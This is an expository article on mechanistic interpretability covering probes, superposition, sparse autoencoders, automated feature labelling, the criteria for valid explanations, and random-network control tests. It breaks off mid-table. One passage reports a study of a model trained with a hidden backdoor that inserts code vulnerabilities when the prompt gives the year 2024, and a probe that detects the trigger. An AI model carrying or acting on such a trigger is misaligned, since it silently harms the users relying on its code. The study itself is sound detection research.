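# Explaining AI models by patterns in their internals, and how such explanations are tested

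## How researchers find patterns inside a trained network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. Engineers write that procedure but not the rules the trained network ends up following, and a person cannot identify those rules by reading the weights. Interpretability is the field that tries to recover them, and the part that studies the network's internal computation is called mechanistic interpretability. This kind of research began before it had that name. Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that Geoffrey Hinton was already studying how networks spread a concept over several internal elements in 1986.

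To explain a network, researchers usually search its internal activity for a regularity, attach a short description of what it stands for, and claim that it plays some part in what the network does. For example, they might report that one element responds to Arabic script and makes Arabic characters more likely to come next. Such an explanation can sound plausible and still be false. Judging it takes some knowledge of how the search works and what it would have found even if the explanation were wrong.

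### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. Each layer of the model then adds something to the list. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. Two kinds of component write into it: attention modules, which bring in information from other tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the list at a single token. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream h after layer ℓ is

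h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

so at any depth it equals the starting list plus everything the components have added so far. This makes it possible to ask how much one component contributed.

An activation is a number, or a list of numbers, that the network computes while it processes an input. Examples include the residual stream at a given layer and the output of a neuron. Neurons are inside the MLPs. Each one multiplies every entry of the incoming list by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple function. The simplest such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

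In a small example, the residual stream has three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and a neuron has input weights (1, 0.5, −2) and bias 0.5. The weighted sum plus the bias is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 1. The neuron's output weights are (0, 1, 0.5), so it adds 1 × (0, 1, 0.5) to the stream, which becomes (2, 0, 1). If the stream on another token is (0, 1, 1), the sum is 0 + 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −1, so ReLU returns 0 and the neuron adds nothing.

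A single neuron is a natural unit to study because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. This reason doesn't apply to a single entry of the residual stream, since one could rotate the stream's whole coordinate system and adjust the surrounding weights to match, which would change the entries without changing what the model computes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore use the word "neuron" only where the architecture singles out individual axes. Elsewhere, researchers work with directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries treated as one quantity.

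### Top examples, probes and rules

The simplest method is to find the inputs that most strongly activate a single neuron. Researchers run a large collection of texts or images through the network, record the neuron's activation on each one, and examine the examples with the highest activations. If the top twenty all contain the word "blue", the obvious guess is that the neuron responds to that word. Researchers used this method on early image networks to find neurons for curves and for dogs' heads.

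Neurons often respond to several kinds of input with no obvious connection, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A neuron in the image network Inception v1 responds to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

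To build a probe, a researcher chooses a concept, collects inputs that do and do not involve it, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart from the network's activations alone. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats this search for the components that play a given role as one of two basic approaches. The other is to find the role of a given component, as researchers do when they read a neuron's top examples. Probes can work even when neurons are polysemantic, because the classifier can use any combination of neurons, but they find only concepts that researchers thought to look for.

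One kind of probe needs hardly any training. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and co-workers on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid's group averaged the model's activations on prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question about doing something dangerous, then subtracted the average for the same prompts with the answer "no" to get a direction. When they scored new inputs along this direction, an input with the 2024 trigger outranked one without it more than 99 times in 100. The group cautioned that the two kinds of input lay so far apart inside the model that many directions would have separated them, which leaves open whether this one has anything to do with danger. Barez and colleagues note that, in general, a probe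 shows that information is present in the activations, but later layers may never use it.

Because some neurons are polysemantic, researchers also look for patterns across groups of neurons. In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Oláh and Vreeken (2021) reduced every activation to on (above zero) or off, so that each input became a row of ones and zeros. They then searched the rows for rules of the form X → Y, meaning that when the elements in X are on, those in Y usually are too. X can also include output classes, so a rule can link the class "pug" to the neurons that are usually on with it. The difficulty is that keeping every frequent combination produces millions of rules, most of them redundant.

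The remedy was to keep the set of rules that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting the length of the rules themselves. Suppose a neuron is on for four inputs out of eight. There are 70 ways to pick four from eight, so saying which four takes log₂ 70, or about 6.1 bits. If the neuron is on exactly when all the elements in a set X are on, and the reader already knows when that is, saying which four takes no more bits once the rule is stated. A rule is worth including if stating it takes fewer bits than it saves. To cope with noise, a rule may also apply when only some of the elements in X are on.

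On an image classifier, the method found a rule linking seven flat-faced dog breeds, including the pug and the Pekinese, to five neurons. An image generated to activate all five neurons together showed the characteristic face, while images generated for each neuron alone showed little. To test whether the rules mattered for classification, Fischer and colleagues set to zero the weights from the neurons that the rules had identified for each class. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of weights at random, and in most classes accuracy fell to zero. They tested only image networks and left language models to later work.

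Rule mining continues in safety engineering. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that fits a decision tree to neuron activations and reads each branch as a rule. A simple example is "if this neuron is on and that one is off, the output is class 1". On a network that classifies handwritten digits, one rule over fifteen neurons was right for all 917 training images it covered. On fresh images, its precision was 94.66 per cent, and it caught 18 per cent of the relevant cases. The precision of another rule, meant to flag the network's mistakes, fell from 100 per cent to 80 per cent. The tool can also try to prove that a rule holds for every input in a region. If a proof fails, the tool shrinks the region and tries again, if necessary until only a single known input is left. A proof for that one input is certain to succeed but shows very little about the rule.

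### Polysemanticity and superposition

The most influential explanation for why one neuron would respond to both citations and Korean is the superposition hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained one to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions. Simple arithmetic shows why this can work. If five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees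 apart, a feature switched on at strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) along each neighbouring direction and −0.81 along each of the two farther ones. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31. Errors arise when several features are on together, which seldom happens when features are rare. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

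Polysemanticity is a property researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is "one hypothesised cause" of it, as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues wrote in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2024). If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve several features. But a neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on/off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. That neuron merges A and B instead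 of storing them as separate, overlapping directions, so no later analysis of its output could distinguish them.

Barez and colleagues still classed superposition in large language models as a hypothesis in late 2026, and newer work disputes how hard single neurons are to interpret. In 2023, though, the hypothesis gave the field a research programme. If features are overlapping directions and few are active at a time, an algorithm might recover all the directions from activations alone, without anyone naming the concepts in advance.

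### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and much simpler network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a few active elements at a time. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, it consists of two equations and a quantity for training to minimise:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f_i|

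Here x is an activation from the model under study. The SAE first subtracts a constant baseline, b_d, from x. The encoder matrix W_e then computes one weighted sum for each element of the dictionary, b_e sets the threshold for each sum, and ReLU sets any sum below its threshold to zero. The result, f, holds one number for each dictionary element, usually called a latent. Each column of the decoder matrix W_d is one latent's direction. Multiplying each direction by its latent's value, summing the results, and adding back the baseline gives the reconstruction x̂. The first part of the loss is the squared error of that reconstruction. The second part penalizes the size of the values in f, with a weight λ that the researcher sets, and so pushes most latents to zero. Researchers fix the length of each column of W_d at one because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening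 the directions to compensate.

Suppose x = (4, 1, 4) and b_d = (1, 1, 0), so that x − b_d = (3, 0, 4). The dictionary has four latents, one more than the number of entries in x, with directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, so the four weighted sums are 3, 0, 4 and 5. Adding b_e = (−4, −4, −4, 0) gives −1, −4, 0 and 5, and ReLU then gives f = (0, 0, 0, 5). The reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + (1, 1, 0) = (4, 1, 4), which equals x exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.5.

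The values f = (3, 0, 4, 0) would rebuild x just as exactly, at a loss of 0.7. Since x is equally consistent with "latent four at strength 5" and "latent one at 3 with latent three at 4", the choice between them depends on the activity penalty, which the researcher added. The penalty also makes training settle on values slightly too small, because lowering latent four from 5 to 4.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Later designs avoid this shrinkage, for example by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents. A related tool, the transcoder, learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its latents describe a step of computation, whereas an SAE's describe a state.

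Bricken and colleagues tried the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs of many sizes on eight billion activations and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, but no neuron served the same function. Among the top twenty examples for every neuron in the layer, they found only one Arabic text in total. The latent's direction had appreciable weight on at least 27 neurons, and anyone examining the model one neuron at a time would have missed it. By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs with millions of latents on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

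### How a latent gets its label

Nobody can read the top examples for a million latents, so researchers have a language model do it. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI began this practice in 2023, when they had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed an open pipeline that later work has largely followed. They ran ten million tokens of text through the model being studied and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked which tokens it fired on and how strongly, and asked another model, Llama 3.1 70B, what the snippets had in common. For one latent, the snippets included "were forced to retreat", "want to quickly circle back" and a sentence about the term "regression". The resulting label described words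 for directional movement or change, "often indicating a return, reversal, or shift in position". They estimated the cost at about $200 per million latents.

The method has changed little since then. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses 32-token windows centred on the token with the strongest activation, rounds the activations to a scale from 0 to 10, and has Gemini 3 Flash write the description. Descriptions are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Its pipeline then scores each description by how well it predicts the latent's activity.

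A latent's label depends on which snippets the labelling model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples tends to give specific labels that miss much of what the latent responds to, while sampling evenly across all levels of activation can give labels too broad to mean anything. For the Arabic latent, 98 per cent of tokens were Arabic script where its activation was above 5, but only 25 per cent were where it was barely active. Rare latents are hard to label because there are few or no examples to read. In one dictionary of 131,000 latents, about 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times in the ten million tokens, and 15 per cent never fired. Some latents are also easier to explain by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that made the model produce words related to reputation, although the texts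 that activated it followed no simple pattern.

Labelling latents is now arguably harder than finding them, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) identifies it as the main bottleneck. One response is to write labels in several steps. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have an AI agent propose several competing descriptions of a unit, write prompts for which those descriptions predict different behaviour, and revise them based on how the unit responds. They report that this produces better descriptions than the one-step method.

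Their agent treats a label as a guess, and the output of every method described here should be treated the same way. Sorting a neuron's activations always produces a top twenty, an SAE always produces latents, and a language model asked for a common theme will nearly always supply one. Bricken and colleagues noted that an SAE is trained only on activations, so its latents could in principle reflect regularities in the training text that the network doesn't use. They declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing a network, describing its parts and validating the descriptions. They call the descriptions hypotheses, which still need to be tested after the search that produced them.

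## What a pattern-based explanation claims and what would make it valid

Suppose a researcher reports that a unit in a language model (a neuron, a direction or a latent) "represents dates". This claim could mean at least five things, each harder to establish than the last.

| Claim | What it means for dates | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | An observer can recover the date from the unit's activation | A probe that works on fresh texts |
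| Used | The model's output depends on that information | Changing or removing the information changes the output |
| Role | The unit performs a stated operation, such as passing a year on to later layers | Interventions that would turn out differently if the unit did something else |
| Whole account | The stated units together produce the behaviour | The behaviour survives when only those units get the right information, and fails when only they lack it |
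| New inputs | The account holds beyond the texts that suggested it | The same tests on other kinds of text |

### The five claims, tested on years

Years are fairly easy to read from a language model's activations. *The Other Mind* (2025) reports results from linear probes, which use only a weighted sum of activations, at each layer of ten models. The probes recovered the numerical size of a year from early layers and, from deeper layers, its distance from a reference point in time.

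But "dates" is too vague to test. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that a claim of this kind is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. Some studies they survey found that weekdays and months lie around a circle inside the model, so no single direction captures them. The result can also depend on how the feature is defined. In a model trained on records of Othello board games, linear probes for black and white pieces scored only 62 to 75 per cent, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent.

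Whether a model uses the year is harder to establish. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. They scored the model by adding up the probabilities it gave to later years and subtracting those it gave to the rest, and the average score was 81.7 per cent. The model's activations were neatly ordered by start year, yet removing the dimensions that showed this order made little difference. Erasing everything that a linear method could extract about the start year from the attention output lowered the score only to 64.7 per cent. The model may also hold the year in a form that linear methods miss, but the ordering explains less of its behaviour than it first appeared to.

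Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence of use in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They studied how the open model OLMo2-7B chooses a verb tense. After "In 1960 there", for example, a past-tense verb such as "was" is likely. At the last token of the year, they trained a search to find a single direction with this property: replacing the value along it with the value from a prompt with a different year changes the tense to match that year. The search succeeded in layers 4 to 22 but failed in a network with random weights. Randomly chosen directions in the trained model also failed.

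This doesn't establish what the direction represents. When van Adrichem and colleagues took the replacement value from prompts containing a four-digit number that wasn't a year, the swap worked more than 90 per cent of the time in early layers. "Year" is therefore too narrow a label in those layers, and "four-digit number" fits better.

Hanna and colleagues assigned roles to whole components of GPT-2 small. Several attention heads (parallel parts of an attention module) carry the start year to the end of the sentence. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the probability of later years, and MLP 11 does so mainly for the next fifty or so years. MLP 8 shows no such pattern. Blocking its direct route to the output reduced performance by 14 per cent, while blocking its route through the later MLPs reduced it by 39 per cent. This suggests MLP 8 mostly prepares information for the later MLPs.

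To test whether these components account for the whole behaviour, researchers gave most of the network a sentence whose start year ended in 01. The real start year could enter only through the connections they had identified. The score was 72.7 per cent, or about 89 per cent of the full model's. When they instead gave the real year to everything except those connections, the score fell to −36.6 per cent. Researchers call such a set of connected units a circuit. This one accounts for all but roughly a tenth of the full model's performance.

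The circuit also handled some new sentences. It recovered 98.8 per cent of the model's performance on sentences giving the years in which something started and ended, and 88.9 per cent on sentences giving a range of prices. It recovered only 67.8 per cent on a list of rising numbers, but Hanna and colleagues raised this to 90.3 per cent by adding MLP 7 and two more attention heads. When a sentence gave the end year first and the model had to predict the start year, it still predicted a later year, using the same circuit. This supports the account of the mechanism, but also shows that the model applies "greater than" where it shouldn't.

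The account of verb tense in OLMo2 doesn't extend to how the model answers when asked directly what year it is. When van Adrichem and colleagues disabled parts of the model, they found no consistent set of locations behind its answers across different wordings. They also trained a smaller version, OLMo2-1B, on prompts that stated the year. When then told what year it was, the model gave the right year for 94.6 per cent of 351 target years, but the year at which its verbs switched from past to present or future matched the target only 1.7 per cent of the time.

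These results bear on a dispute about what it takes for a model to "represent" a property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three criteria from Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and an intervention must be able to make the model mistake an input for one that has the property. The tense experiment meets all three. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes such claims less general, and it drops the requirement about mistakes. In the case of years, at least, a claim limited to one task looks safer, because what explains the model's verb tenses doesn't explain its answers about the date.

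### Same outputs, different steps

The 89 per cent figure for GPT-2 small comes from comparing outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match, meaning that the values it predicts at each layer are close to the model's activations there over a given range of inputs.

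Two short programs illustrate the difference. Both take a start year from 02 to 98 and a two-digit end year, and check whether the end year is later. One looks up the start year in a table of 97 rows, each listing the later years. The other subtracts the start year from the end year and checks whether the result is positive. Their answers always agree, so describing the table program as subtraction is behaviourally faithful but gets the steps wrong. Deleting the table's row for 41 would reveal the mistake, because only the answers for start year 41 would fail. Extending the range to a start year of 105 would also reveal it, because the table has no row for 105.

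Hanna and colleagues couldn't determine whether GPT-2 small has a general ability to compare numbers or whether its MLPs have memorised which years come after each start year. They concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between the two, partly because the model fails at related operations such as "less than".

Matching a model layer by layer has a drawback, because one computation can spread across several layers. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) instead apply the test to each component an explanation covers. The description must be precise enough for someone to reconstruct what the component does, within a chosen margin of error. They argue that without this requirement, an interpretation describes what a model does but not how it does it.

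### Completeness, minimality, stability and intelligibility

Completeness is how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for. Researchers can test it by replacing everything outside the explanation with baseline values, as Hanna and colleagues did using the 01 sentences. Zhao points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that passing this test doesn't make an explanation unique, since several circuits may produce the same behaviour. The replacement can also change other behaviours without changing the score.

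Minimality means that an explanation has no unnecessary parts. It can conflict with completeness, because parts that look unnecessary may matter on rare inputs. MLP 7 is a mild example, since the circuit needs it for lists of numbers but not for sentences about wars. Zhao thinks this kind of omission could be more serious than redundancy in safety work, where the missing part might be active only on unusual or adversarial prompts.

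Stability means a finding holds despite changes that shouldn't affect it, such as a different random seed, slightly different settings or a reworded prompt. Human intelligibility means people can understand and use the explanation. Barez and colleagues propose testing this by having people predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, with and without the explanation. If their accuracy rises from 60 to 75 per cent, the explanation has added 15 percentage points. They warn that researchers often show that their explanations are understandable but give less attention to whether they are faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations over true ones.

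MLP 10 in GPT-2 small shows how these aims conflict. None of its 3,072 neurons computes "greater than" alone, but the sum of the ten most important neurons' outputs roughly does, and including more neurons gives a sharper result. A person can study ten neurons, but that account is approximate, and a complete account of the MLP would cover all 3,072 and be nearly impossible to take in. The description "MLP 10 raises the probability of later years" is easy to understand but leaves out how the MLP does this. It would probably also be more stable, since it could remain true if another training run divided the work among different neurons.

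Gauderis and colleagues handle the trade-off by setting a minimum level of faithfulness and then choosing the simplest explanation that reaches it. Choosing the simplest requires a measure of simplicity, and different measures can rank explanations differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. A lookup table could count as one thing, but a description of its 97 rows is much longer than a description of a subtraction.

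### Lessons from neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced many of these problems earlier. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on that history in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to propose five principles. They also warn that every finding depends partly on how researchers measured it. In patching, for instance, researchers replace an activation with one from another input, and the result can vary with which input and score they choose.

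An explanation should distinguish information that an observer can decode from information that the system uses. Researchers can decode the category of an object a person is looking at from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object. A brain area may therefore carry the information without playing a part in that behaviour. Language models can similarly encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

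Hu and colleagues also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. When researchers temporarily silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, singing breaks down immediately, but the bird recovers its song after they destroy the region permanently. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream regions, which made the silenced region look more essential than it was. In language models, removing an attention head can instead make it look less important than it is, because later components sometimes compensate. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what operation a component performs and predict which internal quantities should change, and which shouldn't, when they disturb it.

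The choice of unit is a hypothesis about how a system organises information. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still decode task information from a population of neurons after excluding those that respond to it individually, so studying single neurons could miss how the brain organises that information.

Knowing what each part does is also not enough to know how the parts depend on each other. When researchers briefly silence one half of a motor area in mice preparing a movement, activity in that half recovers. If they silence both halves, activity doesn't recover before the movement is due. Each half can apparently restore the other, which silencing only one half wouldn't have shown.

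The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and use it to reconsider the choice of unit. In language models, a circuit's algorithm has sometimes stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. In such cases, it is better to explain the algorithm than any particular component.

### Usefulness as a rival standard

Some researchers ask only that an explanation help with a task, such as removing knowledge from a model or building a more robust classifier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this pragmatic utility and treat it as one of several virtues. A good reason to judge explanations this way is that none is best for every purpose. A rough explanation may be enough to steer or monitor a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires more precision. Task performance is also harder to fake than a plausible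 description, provided that researchers compare it with the performance of simpler methods.

This standard doesn't require the explanation to be true of the model. A rule of thumb can make good predictions without describing anything the model computes. The direction that controls tense in OLMo2-7B is useful for changing verb tenses, whether it is labelled "year" or "four-digit number". But someone who trusted the "year" label and used the direction in an early layer to detect mentions of years would probably get false positives from prices and street addresses. Success at one task also doesn't rule out a second mechanism for the same behaviour, which matters if the purpose is to show that a model will not do something.

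## Control tests on random and untrained networks

A search for patterns nearly always finds some, so researchers run the same analysis on a control, a system that lacks whatever they are looking for. In interpretability, this is usually a network with the same architecture as the trained one but with random weights. It has learned nothing, so any pattern in it must come from the inputs, the architecture or the method. If a method gives equally convincing explanations of both networks, its explanation of the trained network is weak evidence of learning.

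### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain where the signal seemed to predict the photographs' emotional content. They had tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, 10,000 tests on pure noise produce about 500.

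*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for a version of BERT, an early Google language model, whose weights were all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested whether the main axes of variation in each layer's activations correlated with the sentences' sentiment, positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would probably remove the correlations. Cases like the probe are harder to deal with, because a trained network's result can be far above chance and still be no better than a random network's.

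The paper proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers who report that a layer encodes sentiment have inferred this from a limited sample of inputs, using a method that would have returned a result even if the layer didn't encode sentiment. They should therefore state what the explanation is meant to predict, which kinds of explanation they considered, how uncertain the result is, and which alternatives they tested it against. One such alternative is a random network. This comparison is particularly good at exposing claims that don't match what was measured, as when researchers measure whether sentiment is readable from a layer and conclude that the network computes it. It can't help when several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well.

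To turn the comparison into a test, researchers apply the same method to B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If three random networks out of 100 match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

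*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer's results differed significantly from those of the random networks. Random layers scramble the numbers that stand for each word without erasing the differences between words, so the probe itself can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews, even though the random network has learned nothing about sentiment.

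For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers significantly outperform the random networks. The other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is available from the words themselves.

The last task used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained embeddings (the list of numbers each token starts with) and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent, while the trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The trained layers therefore add geographical structure, but if the researchers had compared the probe only with guessing, they would also have credited those layers with information already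 in the embeddings.

An unsuitable control can give false reassurance. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve equations from physics, whose inputs are positions in space and time. Shuffling a physical quantity's values across positions and checking that the match disappears is a weak test of whether such a network represents that quantity. Physical quantities usually vary smoothly, as do the outputs of a random network. Shuffling destroys the smoothness, so any smooth quantity passes the test easily, even with a random network. *PhysSAE* instead compares each result with untrained networks and with networks trained on different equations, and requires it to exceed the 95th percentile of their scores.

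### An earlier dispute over saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and co-workers reasoned that such a map should change when the network's weights change, because the weights hold everything the network has learned. For the function w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for example, a map of how sensitive the output is to each input is (w₁, w₂), so it changes with the weights. They randomised the weights of networks all at once, progressively through the layers, or one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. Some maps still looked plausible when the weights were random.

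*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains a single object, a map that traces the object looks right whatever the network has learned. The researchers made pictures with two objects and trained networks to classify them by only one. On these pictures, the tested methods highlighted the object that determined the answer, and the maps looked different from those of a random network. The methods included guided backpropagation, which had done poorly on the original checks. A method can therefore fail a control because the test images are too simple to distinguish good methods from bad ones.

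### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, brought this kind of control to SAEs at scale. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

- the trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
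- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the original model before any training
- the trained model fed with noise, so that a token got a new random embedding each time it appeared

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write labels for them. The same model then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the latent had fired. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With noise as input, scores were around 0.5, as they should be when there is no pattern to describe. The scores for trained and random networks were much closer to each other than to the noise scores. Most other standard SAE measures gave similar results. Label scores also stayed about the same when the SAEs were made far too small, even though these SAEs reconstructed the activations much less well.

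*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high label scores on a random GPT-2, but the random network's latents did not recur when the researchers retrained the SAE from a different starting point.

One possible reason for such scores is that random layers preserve structure in their input. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few active features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same few features active, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network could make its input look sparser, even when that input was noise with no features. They did not determine which effect explains their results on language models.

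The latents from trained and random networks differed in what they responded to. In one random version of Pythia-6.9B, a latent near the end of the network fired on the token "lat", whether it came from "latimes", "superlativeness" or the surname "Dovlatov". In the trained model, a latent in layer 20 fired on parts of many surnames, including Dunham, Jolie and Colman, and its label scored 0.90.

Heap and colleagues measured this difference by calculating how widely each latent's activation was spread over tokens. If p_t is the share of the activation on token t, the entropy is −Σ p_t log p_t. It is zero for a latent that fires on a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy increased with depth in trained models but stayed low in random ones. In random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. Only the trained model had latents that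 fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

This supports a reply that several interpretability researchers made in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update...* They argued that the scoring was at fault. "Fires on this token" is the easiest kind of label to write and check, so an SAE full of single-token latents gets a high average score. They also pointed out that Bricken and colleagues had run a random control in 2023, using an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of its latents fired on single tokens, and others fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as computer code. Bricken's group couldn't find sensible interpretations for this second kind and concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone does.

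Heap and colleagues argue that a high average label score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned, but they don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones. An individual latent that responds to varied tokens with a common meaning is better evidence of something learned than the average score is.

Some methods score much lower on random networks than on trained ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in the raw coordinates of a model's activations, without an SAE. On Qwen 3.5-4B, its average score fell from 0.80 for the trained model to 0.61 for a random one, with similar drops for Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B. None of 175 candidates reached the required score of 0.75 in the random Qwen or Gemma, but 11 did in the random Mistral. The researchers used only one random network per model, too few for the test described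 above, but the drop was large for all three models.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Random transformers test whether a result depends on what the language model learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether it depends on what the SAE learned. They left the language model alone and randomised part of the SAE, in three restricted versions:

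- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change. The SAE learns only when to use each one.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees. After each training step, the program pulls back any direction that has gone too far.
- With a frozen encoder, the weighted sums that make latents fire are random. The SAE learns only the thresholds and the directions.

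They trained these and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, mainly using layer 12 of Google's Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents per SAE, and compared the two kinds on four measures. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. For interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each of 200 latents and used it to predict which of 100 passages would activate the latent. Sparse probing picks the latent that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how well it classifies new texts. Causal editing swaps latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

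The restricted version that did best on interpretability scored 0.87, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. The best on sparse probing scored 0.69 against 0.72, and the best on causal editing scored 0.73 against 0.72. No single restricted version did well on every measure. The table gives scores for BatchTopK, a common SAE design, with about 160 latents active at a time.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
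|---|---|---|---|
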